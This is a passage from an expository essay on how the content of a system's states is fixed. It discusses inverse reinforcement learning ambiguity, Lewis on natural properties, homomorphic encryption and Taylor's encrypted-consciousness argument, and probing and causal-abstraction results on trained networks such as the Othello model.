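The third and fourth pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its goal produces the behaviour, so the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The third and fourth pairs consist of that description and a few extra words. The proof assumes a language in which these additions are short, as they are in ordinary programming languages.

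Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without proving it, that the correct pair for people is considerably longer than these, because it would have to specify all the ways in which people are irrational. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If we preferred short descriptions, we would leave out such details and treat everything people do as exactly what they want, or as unrelated to any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the problem remains if we count running time as well as length.

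### From goals to world models

The same method produces wrong interpretations of a system's world model if we can choose the system's decision rule as freely as its beliefs. Suppose it rains after 90% of a robot's low barometer readings and 10% of its high ones.

| Belief at a low reading | Belief at a high reading | When it uses the cover | How often the belief is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will rain. | It will stay dry. | When it expects rain | 90% |
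| It will stay dry. | It will rain. | When it expects dry weather | 10% |
| The barometer reads low. | The barometer reads high. | When it believes the reading is low | 100% |
| There is weather. | There is weather. | At low readings | 100% |

All four readings predict the same behaviour, and they are about equally simple.

Beliefs, unlike goals, can be true or false. The physical facts include the weather, so anyone can check that the second reading makes the robot wrong nine times out of ten. Goals can't be checked this way, but one could assume that agents usually get what they want, which would exclude the goal of wet parcels. That assumption would not exclude the goal of doing exactly what the robot does, which the robot always achieves. The third reading in this table has the same advantage, because the robot is never wrong about its own barometer. Ranking readings by simplicity and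 accuracy therefore puts the barometer above the rain, which is the distality problem again.

World models also differ because a physical implementation includes a system's internal workings, while Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem considers only behaviour. Suppose the barometer switches an internal state, which then also affects the robot's route and speed. On the fourth reading, the robot has the same belief in both settings of this state, so that reading leaves out a difference the robot uses. Now suppose dark clouds in the robot's camera or a radio forecast can switch the state too. The state can no longer mean just that the barometer reads low. It could mean that the barometer reads low, the clouds are dark or the forecast is bad, but this description gets longer with every new source of evidence, while "it will rain" stays the same length. In a system with many senses and many uses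 for what it detects, simplicity does count in favour of the more distant cause.

Armstrong and Mindermann considered a similar use of internal facts. Alice has a strong hand at poker, but Bob is betting as if he had the only hand that could beat it. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her behaviour in this hand fits both explanations, but the procedure in her head might show whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and therefore what she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if we already know which of her internal states are about cards and which are about Bob. We can't assume that knowledge when her world model is what we are trying to find out.

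### Whether the standard is found or chosen

People face the same limits, yet they mostly agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. On this view, a ranking of interpretations depends partly on assumptions that interpreters bring with them.

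Lewis thought that nature supplies the ranking, and that physicists discover the most natural properties rather than create them. Aaronson partly agrees about grue. He compares grue to a programming language that has no multiplication but has a built-in function for 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Any normal programmer would define multiplication and then forget the original function. He thinks the question of why green and multiplication fit the world is more about the world than about human concepts.

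The case for being independent of the observer is especially strong for computational complexity. In 1965, Alan Cobham defined a class of functions by a short list of axioms that don't mention machines or running times. The class consists of exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The usual boundary between tractable and intractable computations therefore doesn't depend on how people happen to build computers.

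Even if the scores are objective, we need a reason why the content of a state should follow one score and not another. Lewis may be right that some properties are more natural than others, but he would still need a reason why a frog's states must be about the more natural ones. Williams gives a reason for human beings, but it depends on norms of human rationality.

Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, lists "parochial eligibility" as one possible response to the difficulties with Lewis's measure. A parochial standard would measure the length of definitions in the interpreter's own vocabulary instead of the vocabulary of physics. Interpretations that refer to cats would then no longer rank below those that refer to numbers, because we already have a short word for cats. But what the frog's state is about would also depend on the interpreter, since someone with a single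 word for small, dark, moving things and none for flies would rank the readings differently than we do.

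## Encrypted computation and content that cannot be read off

If a warehouse robot's program ran under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting them, the robot could have a definite world model that nobody without the key could read. Even someone who knew the position of every electron in the computer might need longer than the age of the universe to find out whether the robot believed there was a pallet in front of it. If the robot nonetheless has that belief, its content is determined but cannot be recovered in practice.

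### Computing on scrambled numbers

With ordinary encryption, a computer has to decrypt data before it can compute with them. Fully homomorphic encryption lets the computer calculate with encrypted inputs and produce an encrypted answer, which only someone with the key can decrypt. Craig Gentry published the first such method in 2009, and Aaronson, in *My long, complexity-theoretic journey*, thought it might be the biggest advance in cryptography in decades.

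A later version by Gentry and three colleagues uses only whole numbers. The key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit (a 0 or a 1), we take a random multiple of 101, add a small random even number, and then add the bit. A 1 might become 7 × 101 + 6 + 1 = 714 or 12 × 101 + 4 + 1 = 1,217. To decrypt, we divide by 101 and take the remainder, which is odd for a 1 and even for a 0. Here the remainders are 7 and 5, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

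A computer that has never received the number 101 can still calculate with these bits:

| Operation | Result | Remainder after dividing by 101 | Decrypted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 714 + 1,217 | 1,931 | 12 | 0 |
| 714 × 1,217 | 868,938 | 35 | 1 |

Both answers are right, because 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, which ends in 0, and 1 × 1 is 1. Programmers can build any calculation on bits from these two operations.

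The small random parts grow as the calculation goes on. If we multiply 868,938 by 1,217 again, the remainder should be 35 × 5 = 175. This is more than 101, so the actual remainder is 74, which gives the wrong bit. Real systems use far larger numbers. Gentry also found a way to keep shrinking the random parts by using an encrypted copy of the key.

The owner can publish some scrambled zeros, which let other people encrypt data without knowing the key. One of these might be 5 × 101 + 8 = 513. Adding 1 to it gives 514, which decrypts to 1. The set of published numbers is called a public key.

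Nobody has proved that any of these methods is secure, since a proof would have to settle open problems about which calculations are hard. In 2002, van Dam, Hallgren and Ip showed that a quantum computer could break any fully homomorphic method that always encrypts the same data in the same way. This result does not apply to Gentry's method because it adds randomness.

The encryption hides the data but not the list of additions and multiplications. Suppose the robot's program has a part reserved for pallets. An observer with the program could see that the robot's ontology included a category for pallets, but not whether the robot believed one was nearby. The owner could hide the categories too by encrypting the program and running it on a general-purpose interpreter. In a simulated brain, the connection strengths between neurons would be part of the data, so encrypting the data alone would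 hide most of what the categories depend on.

### Taylor's argument

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson asks whether a computer running an encrypted simulation of your brain would produce your consciousness if the only key were hidden in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings. Aaronson made the thought experiment well known, but he credits it to his former student Andy Drucker.

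Jessica Taylor's *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, October 2025) turned the thought experiment into an argument about what we can learn from physics. Taylor focuses mainly on beliefs, which she assumes supervene on physics. If so, there is a function h that assigns a mental state to each physical state of the universe, which makes it an interpretation map for everything at once. She asks whether anyone could calculate h.

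Her first premise is that a computer can have a mind, for instance by running a detailed simulation of a brain. One of her reasons is that if we knew no computer could have a mind, we would also know that we weren't living in a computer simulation, and she finds it presumptuous to claim to know that.

The second premise is that encryption makes no difference as long as the key is nearby. Suppose a company employs simulated people and encrypts them while they work. At the end of the day, it decrypts their reports and claims that nobody experienced any work. Taylor thinks the company can't get all the results of a conscious process without the experience just by adding a layer of translation.

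Third, it makes no difference where the key is, or whether it still exists. If someone moves it a centimetre further away, the simulated workers surely don't stop having minds, and repeating this step can take the key a light-year away. Suppose someone then destroys it. If this immediately changed anything that affected the encrypted mind's behaviour, the effect would have travelled faster than light. If it changed something that didn't affect behaviour, beliefs could disappear and nobody, including the believer, could report it. And if somebody later guessed the key, the mind would presumably have to come back.

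A LessWrong thread with the same title as Aaronson's talk gives a more everyday version of this premise. Three office workers each carry the key to an encrypted mind, and two of them ruin their keys by getting them wet. The third mind, built on the same design as the others, has just produced a convincing proof that it is conscious. The other two can no longer show anyone a proof, but it would be odd to conclude that losing the keys ended their consciousness.

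The last premise is that the encryption is secure, even against quantum computers. It follows that h exists, but nobody can calculate it in a feasible time from a complete description of the physical present. But the encrypted mind knows what it believes, and may even know its own key.

Someone once generated the key, so it might still be recoverable from the past. Taylor replies that a mind's present beliefs can't depend on distant events that no longer make any physical difference, and that the computer could in principle have started in the right state by chance. Millikan and Neander would reject this, because on their theories content depends on history. A mind that started in the right encrypted state by chance would be an encrypted version of Swampman, and they would deny that it believed anything.

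### Whether encryption leaves the mind in place

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which a functionalist has good reason to accept. The interpretation map that uses the key satisfies Chalmers's conditions, since each encrypted bit has its own place in the memory and the transitions are correct for every input. His conditions place no limit on how hard the map is to find.

Aaronson was less sure. In his talk, he explored the view that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic events. Those events would be observable even if the data were encrypted, so an encrypted simulation might not be conscious. He defended this view because it would solve many puzzles at once, and said he had no independent argument for it that he found convincing. Because the view is about consciousness, it is no reason to deny that the computer has a world model.

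Vanessa Kosoy rejected the premise more directly, in a comment on Aaronson's post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*. The post describes a thought experiment by Daniel Gottesman. Alice wants to read some encrypted emails but has only the public key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the upload with the public key, and has the computer simulate her reading the emails. She seems to read them in plain text inside the simulation, but getting their contents out would take as long as breaking the encryption.

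Kosoy thinks Alice would experience nothing inside the encrypted computation. Under the theory in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the universe runs a program only if its physical history would have been different had the program produced different outputs. Whether it would have been different is judged by what the agent knows about physics and mathematics. Alice can't work out how different thoughts of hers would show up in the encrypted data, so by this standard the computer isn't running her. Kosoy allows a possible exception if Alice knows the key or can calculate it in her head.

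This avoids Taylor's conclusion, but it makes whether the computer is running a program depend on how much somebody can work out about it. If Bob has the key and Alice doesn't, the same activity in the same circuits counts as running her program for Bob but not for Alice. Anyone who wants the physical facts to determine what a system computes will find this hard to accept.

Another way to resist the premise is to say that the thinking happens during decryption. A commenter on *celene's thoughts on consciousness* points out that work can be shifted gradually between a computation and its decoding. At one end, the decoder merely relabels the result, and at the other it does all the work, as with Aaronson's waterfall. Someone replies in the same discussion that a key can be made easy to check. Guessing keys and checking each one needs very little memory, and any number of machines can share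 the work, so the search does not resemble the thoughts that the right key reveals. This reply seems correct for short keys.

### Three ways out

Taylor distinguishes physics from reality as a whole, which might also include, for example, a computer simulating our universe. She writes g for the function from states of reality to states of minds, and asks whether g is any easier to calculate than h. There are three possibilities.

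| Possibility | What it means | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mind exceeds reality. | Even someone who knew everything real could not feasibly calculate what the encrypted mind believes. | What the mind sees is only "potentially real", like the answer to a sum nobody has done. |
| Reality computes more than physics does. | Whatever underlies physics could feasibly calculate the beliefs, although nothing within physics could. | Strict physicalism is false, and it is puzzling that we find ourselves in a universe with weaker computers. |
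| Reality contains more information than physics does. | Facts about beliefs exist in their own right, alongside the facts about particles. | Strict physicalism is false, and such facts don't simply reduce to particles. |

She illustrates the second possibility with the Game of Life. If creatures on its grid used RSA encryption, we could in principle read their messages with a quantum computer, but nothing in their world could. She finds this possibility the least problematic and the third the most appealing, but says she doesn't know what to think.

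Taylor objects to the first possibility because a hard calculation seems to produce the mind's experiences, yet it takes place nowhere. J Bostock, commenting on her post, found this possibility the most intuitive of the three and saw no reason why someone who knew a brain's physical state should be able to calculate its contents efficiently. Taylor's objection also seems to confuse two calculations. One produces the mind's next state from its present state. The encrypted computer does this without searching for any key, though more slowly than an ordinary computer. The other, which is the hard one, translates the computer's physical state into a list of beliefs. Nothing has to perform this translation for the mind to have beliefs, just as your brain doesn't have to produce a list of your beliefs from its particles before you can have them.

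### Rainbows and what physics determines

Another commenter compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The light and the water droplets determine how a rainbow looks to somebody. No one could feasibly calculate the exact look from a description of every particle, but people don't conclude from this that rainbows involve anything beyond physics.

Taylor replied that the rainbow might not be a hard case. Describing the present weather from the positions of its particles is easy compared with predicting next month's. Working from a complete scan of a small animal would be long and tedious, but not obviously harder than that. With encryption, the difficulty is almost certainly real. If rainbows turned out to be equally hard, she would say the same about them.

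The commenter then objected more generally that how efficiently an observer can reconstruct something is a fact about observers, not about what physics determines. Taylor agreed that efficiency is an epistemic standard, one that concerns what can be known. She also agreed that being hard to calculate isn't enough to make something an addition to physics. For example, one can define a property of a table by counting its atoms and looking up that digit of an uncomputable number, but no one would think the table had a mysterious extra feature. She thinks the encrypted mind's beliefs are different because the mind itself observes them, and what is observed must be real.

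The beliefs are real if the mind has them, but the mind knows them by being in the relevant states and never has to start from a description of its own circuits. Aaronson said much the same about Alice and her emails, arguing that her success would show nothing new about what physics can compute and would raise only the question of which physical systems count as Alice. So the argument gives no reason to add anything to physics. Taylor called encrypted consciousness paradoxical while defending the post, but no longer thought it was by the time of a later comment on *celene's thoughts on consciousness*.

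### Whether there is one right map

Adele Lopez objected to an earlier step. She replaced the mind with a simulated robot that senses its surroundings and reasons about them, and said that many different functions would connect the physical states to the robot's states in the right way. She said we could construct some that made the robot's knowledge impossible to calculate, but that in practice we avoid them because they are very complicated and we prefer simple functions. According to a later comment in the same exchange on Taylor's post, such functions are part of how an agent connects its picture of reality with its own point of view, and it may not even make sense to call one of them canonical, or uniquely correct.

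Taylor answered that if the mapping is indeterminate, there may be a class of equally good mappings, and her argument could be restated for the class. This is a fair answer, but it shows that her argument has little bearing on whether the mapping is unique, since she assumes supervenience at the start and no later step tests whether physics allows only one reading. The argument does show that, if its premises are true, a system's content can be impossible to recover, even for someone with a complete physical description and the best computers that physics permits.

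Lopez's preference for simple functions works well here. A 256-bit key adds only 256 bits, plus a standard decryption program, to the description of the right map. This is tiny compared with the size of a brain simulation, so the right map still ranks far above the concocted ones. The map is quick to use once somebody has the key, but finding the key by trial and error could take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷, which is infeasible.

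A participant in the thread about Aaronson's talk proposed a measure under which this small addition matters a great deal. An encrypted mind would be conscious, but each extra bit of key would halve its weight, so a 256-bit key would divide that weight by about 10⁷⁷. The measure is hard to reconcile with Taylor's third premise. If the key lies next to the computer, it can be specified by its location, which takes fewer bits than writing it out. Destroying the key would then drastically reduce the mind's weight without changing anything in the computer.

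### Two minds in one run

If one key decrypts the data into the successive states of a mind, perhaps another key decrypts the same data into those of a different mind. The physical facts would then not determine which mind the computer was running.

In one kind of encryption, this always happens. A one-time pad is a random key exactly as long as the message. We compare the two bit by bit, and write 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. With the pad 1011, the message 0110 becomes 1101. Applying the same pad again restores the message, but other pads give other results:

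| Scrambled bits | Pad | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 1011 | 0110 |
| 1101 | 0010 | 1111 |
| 1101 | 1101 | 0000 |
| 1101 | 0001 | 1100 |

There are 16 possible four-bit pads, and each decodes 1101 into a different one of the 16 possible messages. To find the pad that gives a particular message, we compare that message with 1101 and write 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. The same method works for a million bits, so the right pad could turn a scrambled record of a robot's day into a record of somebody's childhood. But that pad would contain everything that distinguishes the childhood from the robot's day. It plays the same role as the table of states in Putnam's rock example.

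A short key can't contain much information. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so it allows at most 2²⁵⁶ readings of a million scrambled bits, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records. Almost all of those readings will be noise. Taylor made this point when a commenter imagined a second key that revealed a barely conscious mind grunting at its noisy surroundings.

The wrong key usually fails even on simple arithmetic. Suppose someone tries 103 instead of 101 on the numbers from earlier. Dividing 714 and 1,217 by 103 leaves remainders of 96 and 84, so both stand for 0. Their sum, 1,931, leaves 77, which stands for 1. Under this key, the computer has added 0 and 0 and got 1, so the interpretation gets the first transition wrong.

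A long run contains many such tests. Suppose a record has to pass a thousand of them, and a wrong key has an even chance of passing each. The expected number of wrong keys that pass them all is at most 2²⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2⁻⁷⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. This assumes that wrong keys produce something like random bits, which cryptographers expect of a good method but can't prove. McCarthy's comparison with cryptograms holds here for the same reason.

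Taylor didn't know whether somebody could deliberately build a run with two readings. This is nearly always impossible for two unrelated records of a million bits each if the scrambled data are also a million bits long. The data and two 256-bit keys come to 1,000,512 bits, so they can encode at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁵¹² of the 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible pairs of records. But homomorphic encryption makes data much longer, which leaves room for a second mind. The easiest method is to run two programs side by side, each with its own key. In this unambiguous case, the computer does the work of both programs, and Chalmers would say that there are two minds.

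Taylor assumes that a simulation can be conscious and concludes that its experiences may be hidden. The paper *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* concludes that her assumption is false. This follows from ambiguity only if a run has several equally good readings and there is always a definite fact about what a conscious being experiences. The second premise is plausible. But a one-time pad provides equally good readings only because the pad supplies the content, and a functionalist can refuse to count such readings. With a short key, there is almost never a second reading, and if an engineer deliberately builds in two, the functionalist can accept that there are two minds. This kind of ambiguity is therefore a reason to restrict interpretation maps, which the triviality arguments had already made necessary, but not a reason to deny that simulations can be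 conscious.

Decrypting the robot's memory with the right key would produce the numbers that an unencrypted robot would have stored. The key holder would still have to work out which of those numbers, if any, stood for pallets, so even the right key would not settle what the robot's states are about.

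## Evidence from trained neural networks

Researchers can read every number inside an ordinary neural network. They can also copy the network, change any of these numbers and run it again, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. So any disagreement about what a network's states represent can't be due to a lack of data about its interior.

A neural network turns its input step by step into lists of numbers called activations. Its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and then fixed, determine how it does this. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, such as what is on a square of a game board. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's output changes to match.

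*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain probing and intervention. In it, you are playing Othello, and something keeps calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You then find two sorts of seeds in a grid, showing the exact position of your game. Looking at the seeds is like probing a network, and moving one to see whether the calls change is like intervening on it. But anyone can see that the seeds form a board, whereas researchers have to decide what to look for in a network before they can train a probe to find it.

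### The Othello network

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a single move can change squares some distance from the disc just placed.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model from random weights to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it neither the rules nor a board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation alone does not explain this result, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training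 data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. At best, linear probes misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. On an untrained network, they misclassified at least 25.4%, so the probes weren't working out the board from the moves by themselves.

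A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The intervention reduced the average number of errors, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

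Smaller networks show why the intervention matters. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a one-layer network makes legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes can decode the board from its activations, but changing this information doesn't change its moves in the expected way, as it does in a four-layer network. Someone who relied on probes alone would credit both networks with the same model of the board.

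The world model is also hard to locate exactly within the network. To control it, Li and colleagues had to alter several successive layers, because later layers otherwise drew on unaltered information from earlier ones. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes that one layer may be enough to read a world model even if controlling it requires changing several.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

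Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, looked at the same network and changed only the labels. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the other player. With these labels, a linear probe was enough:

| Type of probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
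| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Let m be 1 for a disc labelled "mine" and −1 for one labelled "yours", and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when m × t is 1 and white when it is −1. The labels matter because no weighted sum of m and t can separate the two colours. For black discs, m and t are either both 1 or both −1, so each averages zero over the two cases. Each also averages zero over the two cases for white discs. Any weighted sum therefore has the same average for both colours, and can't always be higher for black.

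The two sets of labels carry the same information, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. But there are good reasons to think "mine" and "yours" are closer to the network's own categories. The rules treat both players alike, so the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Nanda and colleagues also found components that respond only to the moves of one player or the other. They could flip a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. A further reason, which doesn't depend on what researchers find convenient, is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so the next layer can directly use whatever a linear probe can read.

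*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) therefore calls the new labels "model-derived". But somebody had to think of the labels before anyone could confirm them with a probe. Nanda and colleagues warned against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagined a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. They concluded that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

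Probes and interventions also can't settle which square each word refers to. If we rotate the board 180 degrees, the word we read as C5 refers to F4, the word for D6 refers to E3, and so on. The starting position looks the same after this rotation, so every legal game remains legal. If we relabel the probe's squares in the same way, the new reading is exactly as accurate as the old one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explicitly includes the convention needed to link words to squares among its "bridge principles". The network's history could supply this convention if people had played its training games on real boards. But a program generated the moves for the network trained on random games, so there were no discs for the words to refer to.

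Even if we take the squares as given, decoding each one with a separate probe doesn't fully determine the ontology. The network might represent "C5 is mine" as a single item, or it might combine a representation of C5 with one of ownership that also applies to other squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that a collection of linear probes can decode the whole board while missing this kind of shared structure, and uses a different type of probe to look for it.

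The network may not rely only on its internal board to predict moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that earlier research found the network first updates this board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often computed the right moves before it had computed the whole board correctly. They suggested it might then use simpler clues, such as whether an empty square is surrounded. Changing the internal board still changed the network's predictions at this stage, so it may use both.

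### Beliefs as positions in a triangle

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of degrees of belief, rather than of a single definite state like that of an Othello board. They trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict sequences of symbols generated by simple random processes with hidden states.

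If a process has three hidden states, an ideal observer's belief about which state it is in consists of three probabilities, which correspond to a point in a triangle. Each new symbol moves the point according to Bayes' rule. In one of their examples, the points the observer can reach form an intricate fractal, and a linear probe recovered this fractal from the transformer's activations. So a simple map assigned approximately correct beliefs to the activations, much as the consistency equation requires. In another example, the activations also distinguished beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

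The researchers knew which process had produced the data, but other processes can produce the same data. For example, the box that shows heads or tails at the first press of a button and then repeats that result might toss a coin on the first press, or it might contain a trick coin from the factory. Suppose a transformer has one pattern of activations before it has seen a result, one after heads and one after tails. Under the trick-coin description, the initial belief is 50% for each coin, which is halfway between the two later beliefs. Under the tossing description, the initial belief is certainty that the box hasn't tossed yet, which isn't between the two later beliefs.

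If the transformer's initial activation pattern lies exactly halfway between the other two, a linear probe can recover the trick-coin beliefs but not the tossing beliefs, because linear probes map midpoints to midpoints. If the three patterns form a triangle, a linear probe can recover either set. The arrangement of the activations can therefore count against an interpretation, but it may still leave more than one.

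### Maps that fit any network

Probes read one property at a time. To show that a network implements a whole algorithm, researchers often use a standard called causal abstraction. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. This is much stricter than the condition Putnam's rock met, because it covers changes that would not have happened on their own.

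A standard example is the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for such sentences has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named (here, the second). If we copied in the value from a sentence where the giver is the first person named, the algorithm would answer "Kristi". To test whether a network works like this, researchers copy the corresponding activations from one sentence to another and see whether the answer changes.

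Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that a network can pass such tests for any algorithm that solves its task, if the map can be as complicated as we like. The proof makes five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
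- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions explain how such a map is possible. Because each layer retains the whole input, the map can use a layer's activations to compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. If someone then changes the variable, the map can supply activations that produce the new answer, since such activations always exist. The map can therefore perform the algorithm's computation itself, even if nothing in the network resembles the algorithm.

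Sutter and colleagues also tried this on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest had learned to complete sentences like the one about the mango. But with a sufficiently complicated map, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained networks of all sizes, so such a match can't be evidence that a network has learned the algorithm.

According to *MetaOthello* (2026), recent research has converged on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process behind the data. This definition has a similar problem. If any method of reconstruction is allowed, an untrained network that preserves the moves has a model of the Othello board, because a powerful probe could work out the board from the moves. *MetaOthello* studies variants of the game in which the same moves lead to different boards. A powerful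 enough probe could read all of these boards from the same activations, including boards for rules the network has never encountered. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) adds that a network's predictions typically depend linearly on its world model, which begins to exclude such cases.

Restricting the map to linear functions seems to help. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly only in fully trained models, and that the maps' success during training followed the network's own progress. They were inclined to take this as evidence that networks encode information linearly, but said they couldn't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes matched the algorithm more accurately than the network solved the task, so even these maps may perform part of the computation. A linear map will also miss anything the network encodes non-linearly.

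Another test is whether a map still works in new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated map on names that weren't in the map's training data, it failed. This is a good reason to distrust the map, even without a preference for simplicity. But some complicated maps did work on new examples that were more similar to their training data, so one still has to decide how different the new cases should be. Description length would let us weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, but we would still have to choose a language for measuring complexity.

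### Counting the explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks so small that they could count nearly all the explanations. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two layers of three neurons each, and one output.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that can produce its behaviour. In the XOR network, they found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes circuits as a way of modelling how components interact, and notes that researchers in the 1990s instead treated some networks as finite automata by sorting their activations into states.

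The researchers then assigned a logic gate to each neuron in a circuit. Each assignment had to be consistent, meaning that translating the earlier neurons' activations into 0s and 1s and applying the gate had to give the same result as running the network and translating the later neuron's activation. They found 45,543 consistent assignments in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR, and found 159 ways of locating them in the network.

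An invented neuron shows how one set of activations can fit several gates:

| Inputs | Activation | 1 if above 0.3 | 1 if above 0.55 | 1 if above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lowest threshold, copies the first input with the middle one, and computes AND with the highest. If several neurons have several readings each, the number of combinations grows quickly. Méloux and colleagues didn't count swapping 0 and 1 as a new reading, so the large total isn't the result of relabelling.

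As with Shagrir's device, the three gates can all be correct descriptions of the neuron. The 85 circuits are also compatible in that each can compute XOR alone, but this doesn't show that each is responsible for the output in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which researchers would have to show that a part has no effect before leaving it out. They don't claim that this would leave only one explanation.

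The problem persists in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that recognises handwritten 0s and 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 suitable circuits. Training a network to compute more functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four functions. These results suggest that more varied demands on a system reduce the number of interpretations but additional parts increase it, whereas McCarthy and Dennett expected the number to fall as systems grow.

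### The same behaviour from different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 networks to track whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which is the task of Kanai and Ma's parity machine. All 30 did so without errors, so they have the same canonical structure on this task, but they don't store the answer in the same way.

To find out which neurons mattered, the researchers ran each network on two sequences and copied some of its activations from one run to the other. They looked for the smallest group of neurons for which the output followed the copied parity more than 90% of the time. This group had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. Anyone who thinks that a system's ontology depends on its internal parts as well as its behaviour can cite this as a real difference between the networks.

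He and colleagues also asked how many interventions it takes to establish a claim about a network's interior. Their answer depends on a quantity D*, which measures how much information each trial gives, on average, for distinguishing the actual network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. Otherwise, an experiment that is sure to establish the claim needs on average at least

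log(1/α) / D*

trials, where α is the acceptable probability of a false claim. If α is 5% and D* is 0.01, this is about 300 trials. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the researchers tested 223 claims about internal mechanisms and established 220 of them.

Finite experiments can therefore settle many questions about how a network works, even though Méloux and colleagues found many rival explanations. He and colleagues' claims can be settled because each specifies which components to consider, what they are supposed to carry, and how reliably. The result can change with these choices. Five versions of the language model GPT-2 differed only in the random numbers used in their training. Each needed two components to carry the answer in sentences like the one about the mango when the threshold was 90%, but some needed three when it was 95%.

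### When different networks must agree

Some results suggest that good predictors learn similar representations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language models on Othello and concluded that they learn the layout of the board. Huh and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that networks with sufficiently varied training converge on representations with the same geometry, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

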